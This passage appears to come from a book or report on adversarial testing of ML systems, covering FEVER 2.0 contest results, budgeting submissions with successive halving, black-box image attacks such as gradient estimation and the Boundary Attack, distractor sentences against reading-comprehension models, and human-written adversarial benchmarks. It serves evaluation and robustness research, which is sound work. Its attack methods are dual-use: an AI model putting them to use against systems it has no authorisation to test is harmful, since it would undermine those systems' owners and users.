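The 76% for NotEnoughInfo is a poor measure of how well the systems resisted attack, because Kim and Allan added these claims to balance the labels and didn't mean them to be especially hard. But "not enough information" claims aren't always easy. The team behind Papelo, one of the target systems, entered a set of only these claims and reached a potency of 64.8%, close to the winner's. The set didn't qualify because it lacked the other two labels.

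The correct label can affect potency as much as the suspected weakness does. CUNLP's multi-hop claims, which require evidence from more than one page, had a raw potency of 88% when the correct label was "supported", 93% when it was "refuted", and 50% when it was "not enough information". A submission that mixed the three equally would have shown 77%, hiding the difference. A breaker should therefore treat "multi-hop, refuted" and "multi-hop, not enough information" as separate families.

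These results also raise doubt about the official ranking. TMLab had 67 correct items in the blind half. Even if the systems had failed on every correct item outside TMLab's two listed families, their failure rate on those 67 would be 75%, below the official raw potency of 78.8%. The official figure therefore seems to include failures on incorrect items, although Thorne and Vlachos had planned to count only accepted items. Between 46% and 64% of TMLab's items were correct and also made the systems fail. For CUNLP the range is 54% to 58%, so either team could have been ahead.

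FEVER is still the usual test bed for attacks of this kind, but researchers lack standard models and metrics for comparing them, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025). The survey mistakenly attributes one of the two zeros to TMLab's machine-written claims. That zero belongs to Paraphrase, which TMLab wrote by hand.

### How the teams used the sandbox

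Kim and Allan give the most detail about the feedback they received. They tested each type of attack on the contest server and list seven systems' results for five individual claims. For example, three of the seven systems correctly labelled the claim "Apollo astronauts did not actually walk on the Moon".

These five claims look like probes. When a submission contains only one item, the total score is that item's score. But this doesn't fully explain the published list, which shows whether each label was correct regardless of the evidence. A FEVER score is zero if the evidence is wrong, even when the label is right. Either the sandbox showed more than FEVER scores, at least some of the time, or the team had another way to get the answers.

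Breakers had another way to query some of the targets. Thorne and Vlachos released packaged versions of the four leading systems from the first contest, which anyone could run without a daily limit. The contest's written rules gave breakers only scores, but a determined team could probe at least half the targets this way.

The five claims would have been a poor guide to the systems' overall strength. Papelo got all five labels wrong but was the most resilient system, at 37.3%. The baseline got four right but was the least resilient, at 11.1%. Part of the reversal arises because resilience requires evidence as well as correct labels, but five claims are also far too few to rank systems.

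The other teams say little about how they used the sandbox. Hidey and colleagues report each family's potency from the contest server, but don't describe dropping or rewriting families in response. Niewiński and colleagues describe their filters and labelling in detail, but mention no feedback from the target systems. The contest therefore can't show how much the scores helped, and its winner may not have used them at all.

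### The repaired system

Only CUNLP entered the fixing phase. It added a new component for finding documents and a set of rules for date arithmetic. Its score on the adversarial items rose from 32.9% to 36.6%.

The repair raised the system's score on adversarial items by less than four points. Kim and Allan mistakenly give the score after the repair as 68.8%, which would mean that it had more than doubled, and they infer that the attacks were too uniform and that the fixers could easily adapt to them. The 68.8% is the repaired system's score on the ordinary FEVER test, where it had scored 67.1% before.

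CUNLP's results on attacks it had written itself also suggest that adaptation isn't easy. On the released half of its set, the repair raised the system's score from 27% to 42% on date manipulation and from 17% to 41% on conjunctions. But the score fell from 20% to 17% on multi-hop reasoning and stayed at zero on multi-hop temporal reasoning.

### Why the best-looking family disappoints

When a breaker tests many equally hard families, the best-looking one owes its place to chance, as the earlier example of 20 families showed. If *p* is the common failure rate, *n* the number of items per family and *k* the number of families, the highest observed rate will be about

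$$p + m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where *m_k* is the average maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 families that all truly cause 40% failure, with 50 items each, *m_k* is 1.87 and the square root is 0.069, so the best family will look like 53%. With five families it would look like 48%, and with 50 families about 56%. Doubling the items to 100 per family lowers the 20-family figure only to 49%.

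Testing twenty families against eight target systems produces 160 scores, which gives the breaker more chances to be misled. If the scores varied independently, the highest failure rate among them would be nearly 59%. A breaker who scans all 160 and reports that "family 12 defeats system 5" is probably reporting a chance result. Averaging the eight scores for each family is safer, but it reduces the error by less than a factor of √8 because the systems see the same items and tend to fail together.

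In practice, families do differ, so a high score is usually part luck and part real weakness. The breaker can estimate the split from the first round of scores. If *m* is the average failure rate across families, *s*² the variance of their true rates and *e*² the sampling variance, a reasonable estimate for one family is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{observed rate} - m).$$

For example, suppose the observed rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 12 points, a variance of 144. Sampling error with 50 items accounts for about 48 of that, leaving 96 for real differences. The fraction is 96/144, or two thirds. A family observed at 62% is 22 points above the average, and two thirds of 22 is about 15, so the breaker should expect about 55% from new items.

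Contest entries are a partial exception. If the systems are deterministic, they will fail the same items in the final set that they failed in the sandbox, so a team can resubmit its luckiest batch and keep the full 62%. This is fair if the aim is to collect failures, but the resulting potency will overstate how well new items from the same family would do.

### Equal shares or successive halving

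The breaker has to find the best attack family with a fixed number of 50-item submissions. Statisticians call this the best-arm problem, after a player who has a fixed number of pulls to find the best of several slot machine arms, each with an unknown payout rate. Here each attack family is an arm and each submission is a pull.

The simplest plan gives every family the same number of submissions. The main alternative is successive halving, from Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It tests all the families equally, drops the worse half, and repeats with the survivors until one remains. In the version by Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, each survivor in round *k* gets

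$$r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{B}{|S_k|\,\lceil \log_2 n\rceil} \right\rfloor$$

further pulls, where *B* is the total budget, *n* the initial number of arms and |*S_k*| the number still in play. The brackets around the fraction mean rounding down, and those around the logarithm mean rounding up.

With 28 submissions and eight families, there are three rounds. All eight families get one submission in the first round, four get two more each in the second, and two get four more each in the third. Each round uses eight submissions, so the search uses 24 and leaves four. The two finalists get 350 items each, whereas splitting the 24 submissions equally would give each family 150.

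Early elimination leaves more items for the finalists but risks dropping the best family, and whether it is worth the risk depends on how the families compare. Suppose the true failure rates are 55% and 50% for the two strongest families and 30% for the other six. The two leaders almost always survive the early rounds. With 350 items each, the breaker then picks the better one about 90% of the time. Under equal shares, three quarters of the items go to the six weaker families, and the breaker picks the best one 81% of the time.

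Now suppose one family truly causes failures 50% of the time and the other seven 40% of the time. There is no obviously weak group to discard, and the strongest family has about a one-in-ten chance of missing the top four after its first submission. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) compares formal error bounds for the two methods and finds the same pattern. Equal allocation is moderately better when every weaker arm trails by the same amount, but halving is much better when one arm is close to the best and the rest are far behind.

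Jamieson and Talwalkar compare the budgets that guarantee success. Let *cᵢ* be the number of pulls needed to tell the best arm from the *i*-th best. The guarantees require budgets of more than

$$B_{\text{equal}} = n \max_{i \ge 2} c_i, \qquad B_{\text{halving}} = 2\lceil \log_2 n\rceil \max_{i \ge 2} i\,(1+c_i).$$

Equal allocation gives every arm as many submissions as the hardest comparison needs. The bound for halving multiplies the submissions needed for each comparison by the arm's rank, so a close second place adds few submissions even when there are many arms. If only the second-best arm is hard to separate from the best, the multipliers with 64 arms are about 24 for halving and 64 for equal allocation. With eight arms they are 12 and 8, so the guarantee favours equal allocation. These bounds are cautious, and the calculation above shows that halving can still do better with eight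 arms, but a breaker with a handful of families shouldn't expect to save a large number of submissions.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Box Thirding*, cite a result that for every method there is at least one problem on which equal sampling does better. A breaker should therefore choose a method that suits the problem they are likely to face. With fact-checkers, the FEVER 2.0 families ranged from 0 to 76%, which suggests that many candidates will be far behind and worth dropping early.

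A breaker also rarely needs the best family. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) studies how often halving returns an arm close to the best. When the arms' gaps from the best follow certain smooth curves, the budget needed hardly grows with the number of arms, because a larger pool also contains more good ones. Settling for a 52% family instead of a 55% one loses only three percentage points, and telling the two apart would take several thousand items.

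### How many families to start with

Textbook halving splits the budget equally among rounds and needs at least one submission per surviving family in each round. With 16 families and four rounds, that takes at least 16 × 4 = 64 submissions. A budget of 28 allows at most eight families.

The obstacle is the single total. If the organiser reported a separate result for each family, the breaker could mix families within a batch and spread 1,400 items much more flexibly. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, prove that halving in batches of *b* pulls makes exactly the same choice as halving one pull at a time if the number of batches is at least

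$$\max\{4,\; n/b\}\,\lceil \log_2 n\rceil.$$

With only one total per batch, the breaker can't tell which family in a mixed batch caused the failures and has to submit each family separately. Testing 16 families in batches of 50 items therefore takes 16 batches, which is well within the budget.

Starting with eight families leaves more submissions for each, but the breaker may never test the strongest idea. Hwang and Park likewise divide the total error into the chance that a good arm never becomes a serious candidate and the chance of choosing wrongly among the candidates. When the budget is very small compared with the number of arms, the first accounts for most of the error. A breaker with 16 good ideas should therefore probably test each one once and then drop most of them, even though one submission is a rough measurement.

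A hard cut after a single pass is good at finding large weaknesses but unreliable for moderate ones, because it is more likely to drop the best family when that family stands out less. Suppose the breaker submits once from each of 16 families and keeps the top four, and 15 of the families have a true failure rate of 40%. If the remaining family's true rate is 60%, the breaker drops it about 2% of the time. If its true rate is 50%, the breaker drops it about a quarter of the time.

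### A plan for 14 days

At two submissions a day, a breaker can make 28 submissions in 14 days, totaling 1,400 items. The following plan adapts halving to 16 families and reserves part of the budget for confirmation.

| Submissions | Days | What the breaker sends | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 unedited originals | set a first baseline |
| 2–17 | 1–9 | 16 families, one submission each | keep the best four |
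| 18–21 | 9–11 | 50 new items from each of the four | keep the best two |
| 22–27 | 11–14 | 150 fresh items from each finalist | estimate the failure rates |
| 28 | 14 | 50 more originals | make the baseline more precise |

Each submission contains one family, defined by both a suspected weakness and a correct label. The breaker writes and checks the first 16 batches before sending any of them, because an early low score may tempt the breaker to make later families similar to the one that received it, which would narrow the pass.

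In the second stage, the breaker ranks the four leaders by all 100 of their items. The breaker needs new items because resending the first 50 to a deterministic system would return the same score. Before writing more items, the breaker also has a new reader recheck the labels.

In the last stage, the breaker has finished choosing and estimates how often the system fails on each finalist. This estimate should use only the 150 fresh items, because the earlier scores helped to select the family.

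Suppose the system fails on 20% of the first originals, and the 16 families average 40%. The system fails on 62% of the leading family's first submission, 52% of its second and 54% of its 150 fresh items. The breaker leaves the first submission out of the estimate and reports 54%, with a 95% range of 46 to 62%. If the system also fails on 20% of the second batch of originals, the family adds about 34 points to the failure rate, far more than chance could explain.

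The plan can't reliably rank two close finalists. With 150 items each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of nearly six points, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance. In that case the breaker should keep both.

A breaker in FEVER 2.0 would have had to adjust this plan, because the final set needed equal numbers of all three labels. The breaker would have had to keep at least one family of each label among the four leaders. The best approach would then be to choose a finalist for each label and give all three 100 fresh items, which uses the same six submissions.

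The breaker should fix the stopping rule before the first submission. For this plan, it could have three parts:

1. Drop a family after the first pass if it isn't among the best four. Don't give it another chance because one of its items looks clever.
2. Stop searching after submission 21, whatever the scores. The last seven submissions belong to confirmation and the baseline, even if a new idea turns up on day 11.
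3. Claim a weakness only if the fresh failure rate exceeds the baseline by more than two standard errors, or about 11 points here. If neither finalist does, report that the search found no weakness of that size.

The second part is the hardest to follow. A breaker who keeps searching until the last day ends up with the best of many noisy scores and can't tell how much of it was luck. Adding items until the result passes the threshold creates a similar problem, because each check is another chance to pass by luck.

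### When the closing date is uncertain

The 14-day plan fails if the sandbox closes on day eight, before the first pass has finished. Hwang and Park's Box Thirding method suits a breaker who doesn't know how many submissions remain. It compares families three at a time. The best of the three gets more submissions, the worst drops out, and the middle one keeps its score and waits for a later comparison.

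In their example with a budget of six, the first three arms get one pull each, and the best of them gets two more. The sixth pull goes to a fourth arm. If the budget ends there, the method returns the arm with three pulls. A breaker using this method would have tested its leading family three times by the fifth submission, and could keep adding new families while the sandbox stayed open.

The middle family uses no submissions while it waits, since it gets no new items until it wins a comparison. One third of the families move up at once, a third of those left waiting move up next, and so on. In the long run, the proportion that moves up is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, or one half, the same as in successive halving. Box Thirding doesn't set aside any submissions for confirmation, so the breaker still has to test the current leader on fresh items from time to time.

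## What probing adds

The 14-day plan gives a breaker 28 numbers. A breaker who can probe may collect that many answers in a minute, and knows which input each answer belongs to. Measuring how much those answers help requires comparing attacks that use different amounts of access against the same systems on the same task.

### The same systems, with and without queries

Jia and Liang (2017) ran a comparison of this kind in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. The systems answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out words from the paragraph. Jia and Liang added misleading text to the end of the paragraph and left the question unchanged. They measured performance by F1, which here gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.

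One version of the attack needs no access to the target system:

1. Change key words in the question so that it concerns something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of roughly the right type, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules.
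4. Have five crowd workers correct the grammar independently, and three others reject any version that is unclear or contradicts the true answer.
5. Add one of the surviving sentences at random.

For example, one question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence to the passage about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean".

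A version with a little probing tries every surviving sentence on the target, at most five per question, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

The version with the most probing drops the requirement that the text be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words. For each position in turn, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever lowers the expected score most. Computing the expected score requires the system's confidence in each possible answer. If three passes fail, the search adds four new random sequences and continues with all five. For a ten-word question, a search that doesn't succeed early takes about 5,400 queries.

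Jia and Liang attacked four systems with every method, using 1,000 questions. They also tested text chosen for one system on the other three. The table shows their average results.

| Added text | Queries per question | F1 on the system it was chosen for | F1 on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 75.6 | – |
| One approved sentence at random | none | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| The worst of the approved sentences | up to 5 | 31.3 | 36.1 |
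| Ten common words | thousands | 46.1 | not reported |
| Ten words, including some from the question | thousands | 6.7 | 51.0 |

Adding the random sentence, which needed no queries, lowered the systems' scores by 32 points. With up to five queries per question, scores fell by 44 points, and with thousands they fell by 69. But when the search could use only common words, scores fell slightly less than with the random sentence, despite thousands of queries. Repeating the question's words mattered more than searching.

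The last column shows a sharper difference. Sentences chosen with a few queries kept almost 90% of their effect on other systems. Word sequences found with thousands of queries kept about 36%, and did less damage to those systems than a sentence that nobody had tested on anything. (The exception was a pair of close relatives: sequences built against a group of BiDAF models also cut a single BiDAF model to 25.)

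The random sentence also worked on systems other than these four. Across 16 published models, 12 of which Jia and Liang hadn't used during development, it lowered the average F1 from 75.4 to 46.6.

Picking the worst sentence lowers scores partly because taking the worst of several tries makes any reader look weaker. People's F1 fell by 3.4 points on the random sentences but by 13.1 when the researchers used the sentences chosen against a model or counted the worst of the human attempts. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to ordinary mistakes, since people chose an answer from the added sentence in 27.3% of their new errors, compared with 96.6% for the models.

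A score-only breaker could send the random sentences unchanged, but couldn't easily choose the worst of five candidates for each question. Random mixtures of candidates would get similar scores, because good and bad choices average out. The repeated-item trick described earlier recovers five results per submission, so testing five candidates for each of 50 questions would take 50 submissions, or 25 days at two a day, and the ten-word search would be impractical.

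### Estimating a direction from confidence values

Image attacks need far more queries than this because a photograph has so many pixels to adjust. The attacker can't see the gradient, so they have to estimate from the scores how each pixel affects the model's error.

The obvious method is to brighten and darken one value at a time and see how the confidence changes. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 values, so one estimate would take more than half a million queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once instead, using random patterns. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the image and queries the model, then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. A pattern that raises confidence in the desired wrong answer counts in favour of that direction, and one that lowers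 it counts against. With *m* patterns, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i,$$

where *x* is the image, *uᵢ* a random pattern, σ its strength and *P* the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the model's confidence in the wrong answer is 10%. Brightening both pixels by one level raises it to 12%, and darkening both lowers it to 8%, so the effect is 2 points per level. Brightening the left pixel while darkening the right raises it to 14%, and the reverse lowers it to 6%, an effect of 4 points. Multiplying each pattern by its effect and averaging the results gives +3 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. The attacker should therefore brighten the left pixel and darken the right, and changing the left pixel has three times the effect.

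Four queries are enough for an exact answer with two pixels, but with 268,203 values, a manageable number of patterns gives only a rough direction. That is still enough to make progress. The attacker takes a small step, keeps the total change within the allowance, and estimates again from the new image. Momentum, described earlier for stand-in models, also steadies these estimates. For attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer, the method's reported median was 11,550 queries per image.

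### When the model returns only a label

Without confidence values, most small changes to an image leave the label unchanged, so the differences in the formula are zero. Ilyas and colleagues therefore query many noisy copies of the image and use the share that receive the desired label in place of the confidence. This multiplies the number of queries. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) ran the label-only version and needed a median of 2.48 million queries, over 200 times the figure with confidence values.

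The Boundary Attack uses random steps instead of estimating a gradient. To get a picture of a bell labeled as an ocarina, the attacker starts with a picture that the model already labels as an ocarina. The attacker blends it with the bell picture to find the border between the two labels, usually in fewer than ten queries. From there, the attacker tries a random sideways step. If the label is still "ocarina", the attacker keeps the step and moves the image a little closer to the bell. After enough steps, the image looks like the bell but is still labeled as an ocarina.

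Most random steps fail, so the original method typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries to reach its best results. Brunner and colleagues chose better steps in three ways. They used smooth patterns instead of pixel-by-pixel noise, because many defences filter out fine noise. They concentrated changes where the current image still differed most from the original. They biased the steps towards the gradient of a stand-in model. The table compares attacks on 1,000 images, each with an assigned wrong answer.

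| Label-only attack | Success within 1,000 queries (%) | Within 15,000 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation from labels | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer from one stand-in | 8 | 9 |
| Original Boundary Attack | 3 | 33 |
| Boundary Attack with better guesses | 10 | 85 |

Transfer attacks rarely succeeded unless they did so early, while attacks that used the answers to their queries kept improving. The stand-in was deliberately an ordinary public model, and a stronger group of models would have done better. Even this weak model helped when combined with queries, as adding its gradient to the other two improvements raised the success rate from 80% to 85%.

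The improved attack needed a median of 5,432 queries, which Brunner and colleagues compare favourably with the 11,550 needed by an older method that uses confidence values. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the older method has to keep the change to every pixel within a limit. Theirs only has to keep the image's total distance from the original below what it would be if every pixel changed by that limit, so it can change a few regions heavily.

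Commercial systems can be easier targets when the attacker accepts a range of wrong answers. Brunner and colleagues got Google's Cloud Vision service to label a photograph of a person as a bear after 346 queries, though the alteration was still visible. They accepted any label that contained the word "bear", as long as no label mentioned a person or a face.

More feedback doesn't always lead to a stronger published attack. Suya and colleagues developed a better attack for models that return confidence values for only their top few labels, but it was still weaker than the best attacks that use only labels. An attacker with confidence values can ignore them, so this gap reflects how much work researchers have put into each setting.

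None of these methods suits a breaker who sees only scores. Getting 5,432 answers for one photograph would take more than seven years at two submissions a day and one answer per submission.

### A contest that allowed probing

The 2017 image contest had shown how well a defence could do against attackers who couldn't query it. Alexey Kurakin, one of its organisers, helped run a contest the next year that allowed queries. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that resisting generic attacks is much simpler than resisting attacks made for a particular model. In their contest, an attack program could query each classifier up to 1,000 times per image and received only the label. Classifiers had to give the same answer to the same input every time and couldn't store earlier queries, which prevented them from detecting an attack in progress.

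Attackers tried to fool the classifier with the smallest possible change, rather than as often as possible within a fixed allowance. A classifier *m* received the score

$$\text{score}(m)=\operatorname*{median}_{s}\;\min_{a\in A_5}\, d\big(s,\hat{s}_a(s,m)\big),$$

where *s* is an original image, *ŝₐ* the altered version that attack *a* produces, *d* the distance between them and *A₅* the five best attacks. The minimum means that only the most effective attack on each image counts. Under the 2017 averages, harmless attacks could make up for one that worked, but here they couldn't.

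Testing every attack against every classifier would have taken a lot of computation, so the organisers planned something close to the successive halving described in the last section. They would start with ten images, drop the worse half of the entries, and double the number of images for the rest.

Brunner and colleagues came second among attacks that had to produce a specified wrong answer. Against the five best classifiers, the original Boundary Attack reached a median distance of 20.2 after 1,000 queries. Smooth patterns reduced this to 15.1, and gradients from two public stand-in models reduced it to 9.5. They also entered a program for the easier task of causing any error. It guessed smooth patterns at random, shrank the change whenever one worked, and placed in the top ten.

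According to Brunner and colleagues, most of the winning attacks relied on transfer from large groups of adversarially trained stand-ins, even though attackers could make 1,000 queries per image. Suya and colleagues put attacks that combine stand-ins with queries in a separate group, called hybrid. Some use a stand-in to choose a starting point or promising directions. Others use the target's answers to retrain the stand-in so that it resembles the target more closely.

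The winning defence came from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), a paper on training classifiers to resist altered images. The paper reports that attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up. Brunner and colleagues learned from other contestants that most leading classifiers used adversarial training with several models. Denoisers, the type of defence that won in 2017, were "notably absent". Their absence would make sense if denoisers mainly stop attackers who can't adapt to them, though the contestants may also have read how easily Athalye and Carlini broke one.

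### People who can see the answers

Researchers who probe text systems often rely on people, because changing even one word may change the correct answer. A person writes an item, sees the model's answer and tries again.

*Adversarial NLI* collected items in this way over three rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a new model and set aside a new test set, so writers in later rounds faced a model trained on earlier attacks. The writers also explained their items. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later labelled the development items from all three rounds by the kind of inference they required, to find which kinds models handled worst.

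Dynabench, an online platform, turned the procedure into a general service. It presents a task and a live model, and counts an item as successful if the model gets it wrong and people can get it right. In 2022 a workshop on adversarial data used Dynabench for a contest in which each team submitted 100 questions about short passages. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes the leading entry, from linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin. The model got 62% of their questions wrong, though the organisers had not yet validated this figure.

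The team started with a long list of linguistic phenomena, much as a breaker without access to the model would. It then tried examples of each on the model outside the official contest. The model's performance on most of them was "impressively good", and only a few strategies fooled it more than half the time. The team used those strategies for its official questions.

A score-only breaker could have done some of this by comparing families. But the team also asked questions that had no correct answer. Given a passage about Stephen Austin, who colonised Texas, they asked who had won a Golden Globe, and the model confidently answered "Stephen Austin". They concluded that it was choosing a prominent name because the question began with "who". When they asked a garbled question instead, it returned words close to the part of the passage that most resembled the question. Both questions were useful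 experiments for a breaker who could probe the model, although neither could have gone into a test set, where every item needs a correct answer.

The team then wrote valid questions that these habits led the model to answer incorrectly. According to one passage, the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked where the show was on June 13, 1935. The model chose the Dixie Tabernacle, apparently because the day and month matched.

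The team spent five to ten minutes on a passage, sometimes with about ten people in the room, and skipped passages that offered little material for questions. The 62% therefore doesn't measure how often the model fails on comparable questions about arbitrary passages. There was also no control group, since nobody asked the same linguists to write 100 questions without seeing the model.

### Questions from writers assigned at random

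*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger experiment that did have a control group. The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions that would fool the language model BERT, to do the same with another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model to consult. The 741 workers wrote about 150,000 questions on the same 10,000 passages. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

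The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from different conditions. If fooling a model produces better questions in general, models trained on those questions should do better on new material, but they did better mainly on other adversarial questions. RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of one such set after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and to 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. But on nine of 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, by more than ten points on six.

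Writers who saw the model's answers also asked about different things. Of the test questions written without a model, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in an equal number of questions that BERT got wrong. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about something else. This makes probing efficient, but the resulting collection covers the task unevenly.

Part of the harm seems to come from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. Training on a random selection of all the questions written to fool it usually gave better results. On a dataset of biomedical questions, for example, BERT scored 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it, 30.3% after training on the random selection and 35.1% after training on ordinary questions.

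These results concern training, and a question can be poor training material while still exposing a real fault. For breakers, the more relevant result is how the questions that fooled BERT affected a model the writers hadn't seen. Before any training on the new questions, RoBERTa got only 7.3% of them exactly right, compared with 32.7% of the ordinary questions. Most of BERT's failures were therefore RoBERTa's as well. (ELECTRA's published scores in this one comparison, before training on the new questions, mostly match BERT's to the decimal, which looks like a copying error.)

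The overlap shows that the questions that fooled BERT didn't just exploit quirks of BERT, but it doesn't prove that the two models shared a deep weakness. They had learned from the same 23,100 examples, and their low scores even on ordinary new questions suggest that they also shared habits about answer length. Some questions may also have been wrong, since other workers checked only about a fifth of them.

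### Twenty rounds instead of one

A model that never changes may let writers repeat the same few tricks. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model that keeps learning would push writers beyond those tricks. They compared three conditions: no model, a fixed model, and a model retrained after every round. In each condition, writers produced 550 items a round for 20 rounds, all based on the same ten passages. About 7,000 of the 11,000 items in each condition passed checks by other workers. Researchers wrote the test set of nearly 1,000 items without consulting a model.

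For the first four rounds, ordinary items gave the best results. By round 20, the model trained on items written against the changing model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for humans, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary items. The items written against the changing model were also more varied and harder to guess from surface clues. They cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged a few of them better value than many ordinary ones.

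Some of this benefit was specific to the model in the loop. The 26% reduction implies that this model scored about 79% when trained on ordinary items, more than five points lower than with adversarial ones. The researchers also used the same items to train ALBERT, a newer model that no writer had seen. It scored 85.8% with the adversarial items and 83.1% with the ordinary ones, about half the advantage seen in the original model.

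The two studies have different main findings but similar results on outside datasets. Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of questions and found little benefit on outside datasets. Wallace and colleagues collected 20 rounds and found a clear benefit on the same ten passages, but all three conditions did about equally well on two outside datasets. Neither study gives much reason to think that items written against a model teach other models to handle unfamiliar material.

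### The Last Translation Benchmark

A more recent project asks contributors to write texts that many systems mistranslate. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages between May and September 2026. Each contributor writes a text and a correct translation, sees how up to ten models translate the text, and writes rules that a good translation must satisfy. At least eight of the ten models must break a rule. Another contributor then checks that a human expert could translate the text correctly. A valid example took ten attempts on average and cost about 12 cents in computing.

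In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. The models used a feminine word for "nurse" when translating this into Czech, although holders of a men's record are men. Another contributor asked in Italian how to say "formaggio" in English. Most models translated the question as "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer.

Models that contributors couldn't see also did poorly on their examples, which suggests that contributors found more than quirks of the visible models. Of the 29 models tested on a difficult subset, 19 were hidden from contributors, and the best of these passed 21% of the examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which contributors could see, had the highest score at 43.7%. The groups aren't perfectly matched, and the acceptance rule allows one or two strong models to pass each example. But visible and hidden models of middling strength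 scored about the same, roughly 15 to 18%.

The models could do nearly all the translations but hadn't noticed what each text required. When they received the contributors' rules along with the text, their average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When they wrote their own rules first, it reached only 13%.

This also bears on whether language models can replace human breakers. Zouhar and colleagues say, anecdotally, that reviewers typically rejected examples and rules written by language models for being too generic or missing the main difficulty. They add that benchmarks built by automatic search often contain unnatural text. Some of the contributors' own examples were also unnatural, such as one that asked for a German sentence without vowels.

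### Which failures each kind of access finds

Breakers without probing plausibly find faults that many systems share and a person can explain, while breakers with probing find narrow faults in one system. The evidence for the claim about breakers without probing is fairly good when people write the items. These writers have to start from a reason why a system might fail, and that reason often applies to other systems. Jia and Liang's random sentences lowered the scores of all 16 models, and hand-written rules came first in the fact-checking comparison by Thorne and colleagues. Altered photographs are an exception, because they can transfer between models even when no one can say what the altered pixels mean.

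Probing led Jia and Liang to ten-word sequences that exploited faults specific to the model probed, but most of the human examples found with probing exposed faults that other models shared. The linguists found that a model matched words instead of following the question, much the same fault that Jia and Liang had exploited five years earlier without any queries. The questions that fooled BERT also fooled RoBERTa, and translations chosen to defeat ten models defeated 19 others.

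Whether the items work only against the probed model seems to depend on how the breaker uses its answers. A search that makes thousands of choices against one model, with no requirement that the result make sense, can fit that model's quirks very closely. Query-built images are probably narrow for the same reason, though Brunner and colleagues don't report testing theirs on other classifiers. A person who makes ten attempts and needs an item that other people will accept has much less opportunity to do this. A breaker who wants general faults can reduce the risk further by probing several systems and testing the finished items on one that wasn't probed.

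Attackers can also learn about a particular target without probing it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) surveyed image attacks in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* and found that information about the model itself helps attackers most. But attackers without it could become almost as effective by using knowledge of the training data or the training process.

Probing has the clearest advantage after a developer has repaired the system. Jia and Liang retrained a reading system on paragraphs with misleading sentences, and its F1 on their attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, so the fault looked mostly fixed. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, F1 fell to 39.2, barely above the 34.3 of the system without the extra training. The retrained system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject familiar fake answers. A breaker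 who sees single answers can discover such a shortcut by moving one sentence, while a breaker who sees only scores has to think of it in advance and use a submission to test it. Current language models have the same problem. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attackers who adapted to defended models broke defenses that had appeared robust on fixed test sets.

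## Setting access rules and reading the result

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had passed their fixed tests, and those results were accurate for the items the tests covered. Whoever commissions a test has to decide how much a pass should count for, which depends on who wrote the items and what they could see of the system while writing them.

### Failures and passes

One valid failure proves that a weakness exists. If the hidden sentiment classifier labels "I'm mad for this movie!" hostile, later successes don't change that. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it only puts an upper bound on how often the system fails on items like the ones tried.

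*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest built around this difference. Programs would tell pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles, and could decline to answer. One wrong answer would break a program if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed. The main prize would go to the first program to remain unbroken for 90 days.

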